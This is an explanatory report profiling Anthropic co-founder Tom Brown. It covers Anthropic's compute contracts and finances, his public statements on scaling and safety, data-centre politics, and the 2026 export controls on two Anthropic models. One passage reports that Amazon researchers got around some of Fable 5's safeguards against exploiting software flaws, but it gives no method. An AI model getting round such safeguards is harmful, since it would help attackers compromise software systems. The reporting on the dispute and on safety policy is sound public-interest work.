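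| Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |

Anthropic announced the Amazon deal on April 20, putting it at more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium chips and expected nearly one gigawatt of them by the end of 2026. Amazon said the deal also covers tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its general-purpose processor.

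Beyond the hosting contract, Anthropic has agreed to take more TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The final cost depends on how much capacity the providers deliver and on what terms. Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPUs, leases equipment to Anthropic and offers it credit to pay the rent. Forlini puts that credit at up to $42 billion.

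The SpaceX contracts, for capacity on Nvidia chips, grew quickly. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gave a reported price of $1.25 billion a month. By October, the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, effective once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Either side can cancel after the first few months of 2027, so Anthropic could lose the capacity while it still needs it.

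Anthropic is also moving toward data centers of its own. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build them in the United States with Fluidstack. The filing describes a broader program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the chips. Forlini gives the rent as $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic secures buildings and power early because they take longest, and it delays choosing chips until it knows better what it needs, so that a wrong forecast costs less.

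The newest total, from the November 10 amendment, is $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of it is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due from 2031 to 2045. The November 2 total of $895.4 billion excluded the later TPU capacity, which would raise it above $1 trillion. These totals may already include the $50 billion plan, so adding it could count the same money twice.

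Earlier press totals vary because reporters added up different things. Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion combines the later TPU capacity with $417 billion that Forlini calls a single deal signed on December 31, 2025. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) more plausibly describes the $417 billion as future compute and infrastructure leases. Kahn's figure of "at least $389.9 billion" for four suppliers adds three minimum payments to a maximum of $120.5 billion for SpaceX.

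Anthropic may never have to pay some of this money. About $213.8 billion depends on conditions or on cancellable contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. For example, Anthropic would not owe $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda if Lambda failed to secure a lease on its building. These terms protect Anthropic from some bills, but they also mean that capacity it is counting on may not arrive.

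### Can Anthropic pay for it?

Kahn mainly objects that Anthropic has fixed bills but variable income. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. By Sean's arithmetic, the minimum payments owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone average about $34 billion a year. That is roughly half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

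A second worry is that Anthropic's suppliers Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell competing AI products, own shares in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first, or learn enough about its business to compete better. The financing is also partly circular, since these companies invest in Anthropic and Anthropic pays them for computing. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares in 2026 and Amazon about $5 billion, and that Amazon may provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity. If demand for AI fell sharply, these companies might become less willing to invest just when Anthropic most needed the money to pay them.

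Anthropic is relying first on revenue growth to meet its compute commitments. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on compute, and a year later it spent 55% of a much larger revenue. It is also offering discounts to business customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments of their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Sean calculates that, with unused credit, it could cover the next year's commitments about twice over, even before selling shares to the public.

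That answer is convincing for the next year or two. It is weaker for the 2030s, because a reserve of that size could not cover $900 billion if revenue stopped growing, and Anthropic expects growth to slow.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on each of its suppliers by using several types of chip and more data centers of its own. It also wants to design chips, and in August 2026 it hired Amir Salek, who ran Google's TPU business until 2022. Salek works on the compute team and reports to James Bradbury, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). Tom Blomfield, a founder of the British bank Monzo, had joined the same team in July, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic*. In October, Google's head of data center design moved to Anthropic, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Google is losing veteran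 infrastructure talent to Anthropic*.

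## What has he said in public, and what is his role in Washington?

Brown's public record consists of one technical talk, a few interviews and, in 2026, several appearances with US officials. In 2020 he asked other researchers to make language models more reliable. By 2026 he was negotiating with the Trump administration on Anthropic's behalf and asking governments to approve data centers.

### The 2020 talk

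Three months after the GPT-3 paper, Brown (2020) explained the project to other researchers in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*. He called himself one of many authors and credited nearly all of OpenAI. Going into the project, he had thought there was about a 60% chance that GPT-3's loss would stay on the predicted curve. He said the physicists behind the scaling laws were more optimistic because they trusted "the law of straight lines". He described himself as only "tangentially related" to their research, although he is a co-author of the scaling laws paper.

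Brown thought more work would fix some of GPT-3's faults. He said the model was "incredibly expensive and inconvenient" to train and run, since its main innovation was its size. Its design was already out of date compared with Google's language model T5, and it was "just really bad" at tests like ANLI.

Other faults came from deep learning in general, and he expected GPT-4 to have them too. Nobody could tell what was going on inside the model. It was not robust, giving unreliable probabilities and behaving strangely when a text took an unusual turn. It also kept the biases of its training data. Brown called work on these problems "the most obvious public good" because every research group could immediately use what any one of them discovered. A company has less reason to pay for research that helps its competitors just as much, which is presumably why he appealed to researchers in general.

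His hosts let him speculate, and he chose to look five to ten years ahead, but he began by saying that he didn't know what would happen. He recommended that researchers spend two hours every couple of years writing down what they expected from AI and what would change their minds. He was "pretty certain" only that the stakes were rising, because far more resources were going into AI. He thought it would probably "permeate every aspect of our lives" within five to ten years, or between 2025 and 2030. That prediction is too vague to score exactly, but he was right about the direction.

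### From fifty years to under ten

Brown next discussed safety on record in a filmed conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, from the winter of 2024–25. According to a summary by the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI, he said the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, "creates healthy incentives". It gives teams inside the company a reason to care about safety, makes the company's decisions easier for outsiders to follow, and settles in advance what happens if Anthropic cannot make a model safe.

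That summary is partly machine-generated and contains at least one mistake. According to the summary, Brown told his 2020 audience that he was working on interpretable and robust models at Anthropic, which did not exist until January 2021.

His interview with Y Combinator in August 2025 covered more of the business. Summify's machine-made summary gives the substance of what he said but may not quote him accurately. According to the summary, the scaling laws convinced him that large models could change the world, and he and his colleagues left OpenAI because they were worried about safety and wanted an institution that could handle the consequences of advanced AI.

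Anthropic had an early version of Claude running inside the messaging program Slack by mid-2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company held Claude back because it was unsure how the model would affect society and did not yet have the systems to serve many users. Brown also said that spending on AI compute was on course to triple every year, which would multiply it by 27 in three years. He named electricity and building permits as the main bottlenecks, especially in the United States.

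On September 2, 2026, Brown appeared with Howard Lutnick at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Governments control permits, so it made sense for Anthropic's head of compute to address their ministers. The setting was promotional, as Lutnick had arranged similar conversations with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, and he told Axios that he wanted American technology to succeed around the world (*Lutnick's G20 summit flex*, 2026).

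Brown told the ministers that scaling research in 2019 had cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from the 50 years his friends had suggested to "on the order of under 10 years", according to IANS. He said the research showed which combinations of compute, data and model size produced "a given level of intelligence", and that his group founded Anthropic because of the confidence this gave them. If the ten years run from 2019, he expected human-level AI before 2030.

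He sounded much less certain at the time. The scaling study measured how well models predict text, and Brown pointed out in 2020 that it had not examined whether better prediction led to better performance on other tasks. GPT-3 supplied much of the evidence that it did before he left OpenAI, so his later account is believable as a summary of those two years. But no scaling law gives a date for human-level AI, because a forecaster must also guess how low the prediction error has to go and how fast companies will add compute.

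Brown's last major appearance that month was a September 29 panel with Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for the launch of America.gov, an AI-based website for federal services. CEOInterviews.AI's listing places the panel at the White House, but a photograph in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) shows the launch at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington. The investor Gavin Baker moderated the 26-minute discussion. According to the listing, Huang talked about energy and jobs, and Musk about China's larger electricity supply. The panel also discussed computing in space and a safety pact under which companies would "grade each other's homework". The listing does not make clear what Brown said.

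### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

Together, Brown's statements imply an argument for Anthropic's strategy. More compute reliably makes models better, so human-level AI is probably coming soon, whoever builds it. The people who build it will influence how well it goes, so a company that cares about safety should be among the leaders, where it can study the strongest models and affect what competitors and governments do. Staying there takes enormous amounts of compute. Brown has stated the first part of this argument and the general aim, that "things go well for everyone", but the steps between them are inferred.

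The obvious objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race it is worried about. Each strong model it releases gives competitors a reason to hurry, and its orders for chips and power help pay for the industry's expansion. A faster race leaves less time for the research on interpretability and robustness that Brown asked for in 2020. Any company could also use the argument for joining the race to justify building what it already wanted to build.

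Anthropic's usual reply is that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that dropping out would leave it to less careful developers. The strength of this argument depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the field and how much it improves what other developers do, neither of which has been measured well. Even a modest influence on competitors' safety practices could justify taking part if they would be moving almost as fast without Anthropic, but that influence would need to be much larger if Anthropic has brought powerful AI forward by a year or two.

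The early Claude is the best test case in Brown's own account for the claim that one company's restraint doesn't stop the others. Anthropic held back, and OpenAI set off the public race with ChatGPT anyway, which supports the claim. But Anthropic wasn't ready to serve a large number of users, so it gave up less by waiting than it might appear. It joined the competition once ChatGPT had succeeded.

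An agreement among all the leading companies would avoid part of the problem, because none of them would fall behind the others by being careful. On the day of the America.gov panel, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. But it relies on the companies to police themselves, and Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed it and called it only "a start".

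Some experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

In the 2020 talk and the published accounts of his later appearances, Brown does not answer the race objection or explain how his appeal for more data centers fits with Amodei's support for slowing down. The two positions are compatible if the extra compute goes mainly to safety research or to running existing models, but he hasn't said that it will. In 2020 he told researchers to write down what would change their minds, but he hasn't said publicly what evidence would persuade him that Anthropic should build more slowly.

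### Do data centers bring jobs, taxes and power?

At the G20 meeting, Brown urged officials to grant permits for data centers in their own countries, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Back in Trump's Favour, Says US Commerce Chief*. He also praised a Trump post that called data centers a source of prosperity. "They produce a ton of jobs. They produce taxes," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Lutnick*. He added that "the way that we design them" now brings more power to the grid. Brown has an interest in this, since his job is to secure data center capacity.

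He is right about jobs during construction. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. But most of those jobs end when the building is finished, and a completed data center needs far fewer people to run it. The tax benefit depends on how much tax a state or town gave up to attract the project.

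His point about power is the weakest of the three. A data center can raise other people's bills by competing with them for the available electricity, and the utility may also spread the cost of new lines and substations over all its customers. A site that brings its own power plant eases the competition for electricity if the plant covers the site's full demand, including at the busiest hours. Whether other customers' bills rise because of the new equipment depends on who pays for it. Brown said Anthropic supports the administration's ratepayer pledge, which addresses the worry about bills but doesn't show that they have stayed down. Anthropic also rents much of its capacity from other companies, so it does not design all the sites it uses.

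On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' complaints. The votes show that many of the people who would live near the sites doubt they would benefit. They don't prove that data centers leave a town worse off, and places with an unpopular project are more likely to hold a vote.

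### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic was already in conflict with the Trump administration before Brown took on a political role. It had refused a Pentagon contract that lacked explicit bans on using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never applied to a US business.

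The June dispute concerned two new models. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations. Fable 5, released to the public on June 9, had safeguards against such use. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports, based on two unnamed sources, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem in calls with White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11.

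The next day Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. The company needed government approval before it could offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the government's rules also count giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

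Bloomberg News obtained a copy of the letter, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also reports that Lutnick signed it. The claim that the government gave no earlier warning comes from an unnamed source close to Anthropic.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that people could get similar results from other models. More than 100 independent cybersecurity experts called for the controls to end. In *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, Kahn (2026) thinks the company was probably right on the technical point but handled the politics badly. Politico had reported that Amodei turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that Bessent told him he was making "a bad decision".

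Technical staff held the first talks in Washington. They included Nicholas Carlini, who had worked with Brown on the bird-and-bicycle contest. Those talks had ended without a deal by June 16. Anthropic later put Brown and Sarah Heck, its head of policy, in charge of the negotiations. Heck had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term.

There is less evidence that Brown's personality rescued the talks. *Anthropic's White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wired report in which an unnamed person involved in the calls said that Brown "can actually engage" and called Amodei a "weirdo". Other unnamed officials described Amodei as aloof and hard to reach. Anthropic disputed this, saying he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the White House's call. The officials had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, which gave them a reason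 to blame its chief executive.

The Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 26 that it would relax the controls on Mythos, and it lifted those on Fable on June 30, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also agreed to develop, with the government and several other companies, a shared method for judging how dangerous a given bypass is. These are the only concessions on public record.

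The government seems to have made a concession too. According to press accounts, officials had demanded safeguards that nobody could get around, which many AI security experts considered impossible with current methods. The dispute was therefore about the lack of robustness that Brown had warned about in 2020.

Brown probably helped, but the timing makes it hard to say how much. On June 18, six days before Pearl described Brown's part in the talks, Politico reported that the two sides were already working on a deal that included the shared method. He may have been involved by then, or he may have finished what the technical staff had started. Axios later called him "instrumental in patching up the relationship" and reported that he had spoken several times with Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

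Lutnick told Axios on September 1, "We trust Anthropic," and added that the company had "done what we asked". In the published quotes, he did not say what that was. Five days earlier, a federal judge had ruled for Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, but the company was still fighting a separate Pentagon designation in another court.

### His political role

The Wall Street Journal profiled Brown in October 2026 and called him a Republican. Alex Shultz points out in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (2026) that the Journal did not attribute that description to anyone. The profile also cites unnamed people who said Brown has privately described himself as an ally of the party. Brown's few earlier federal donations went to Democrats, but in 2026 he gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group. Shultz reports that he also gave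 $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee.

Brown is part of Anthropic's larger effort to improve relations with the administration. After the Pentagon dispute, the company hired several former Trump officials and Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with Republican ties. Amodei also remains involved in Washington and signed the September safety accord himself.
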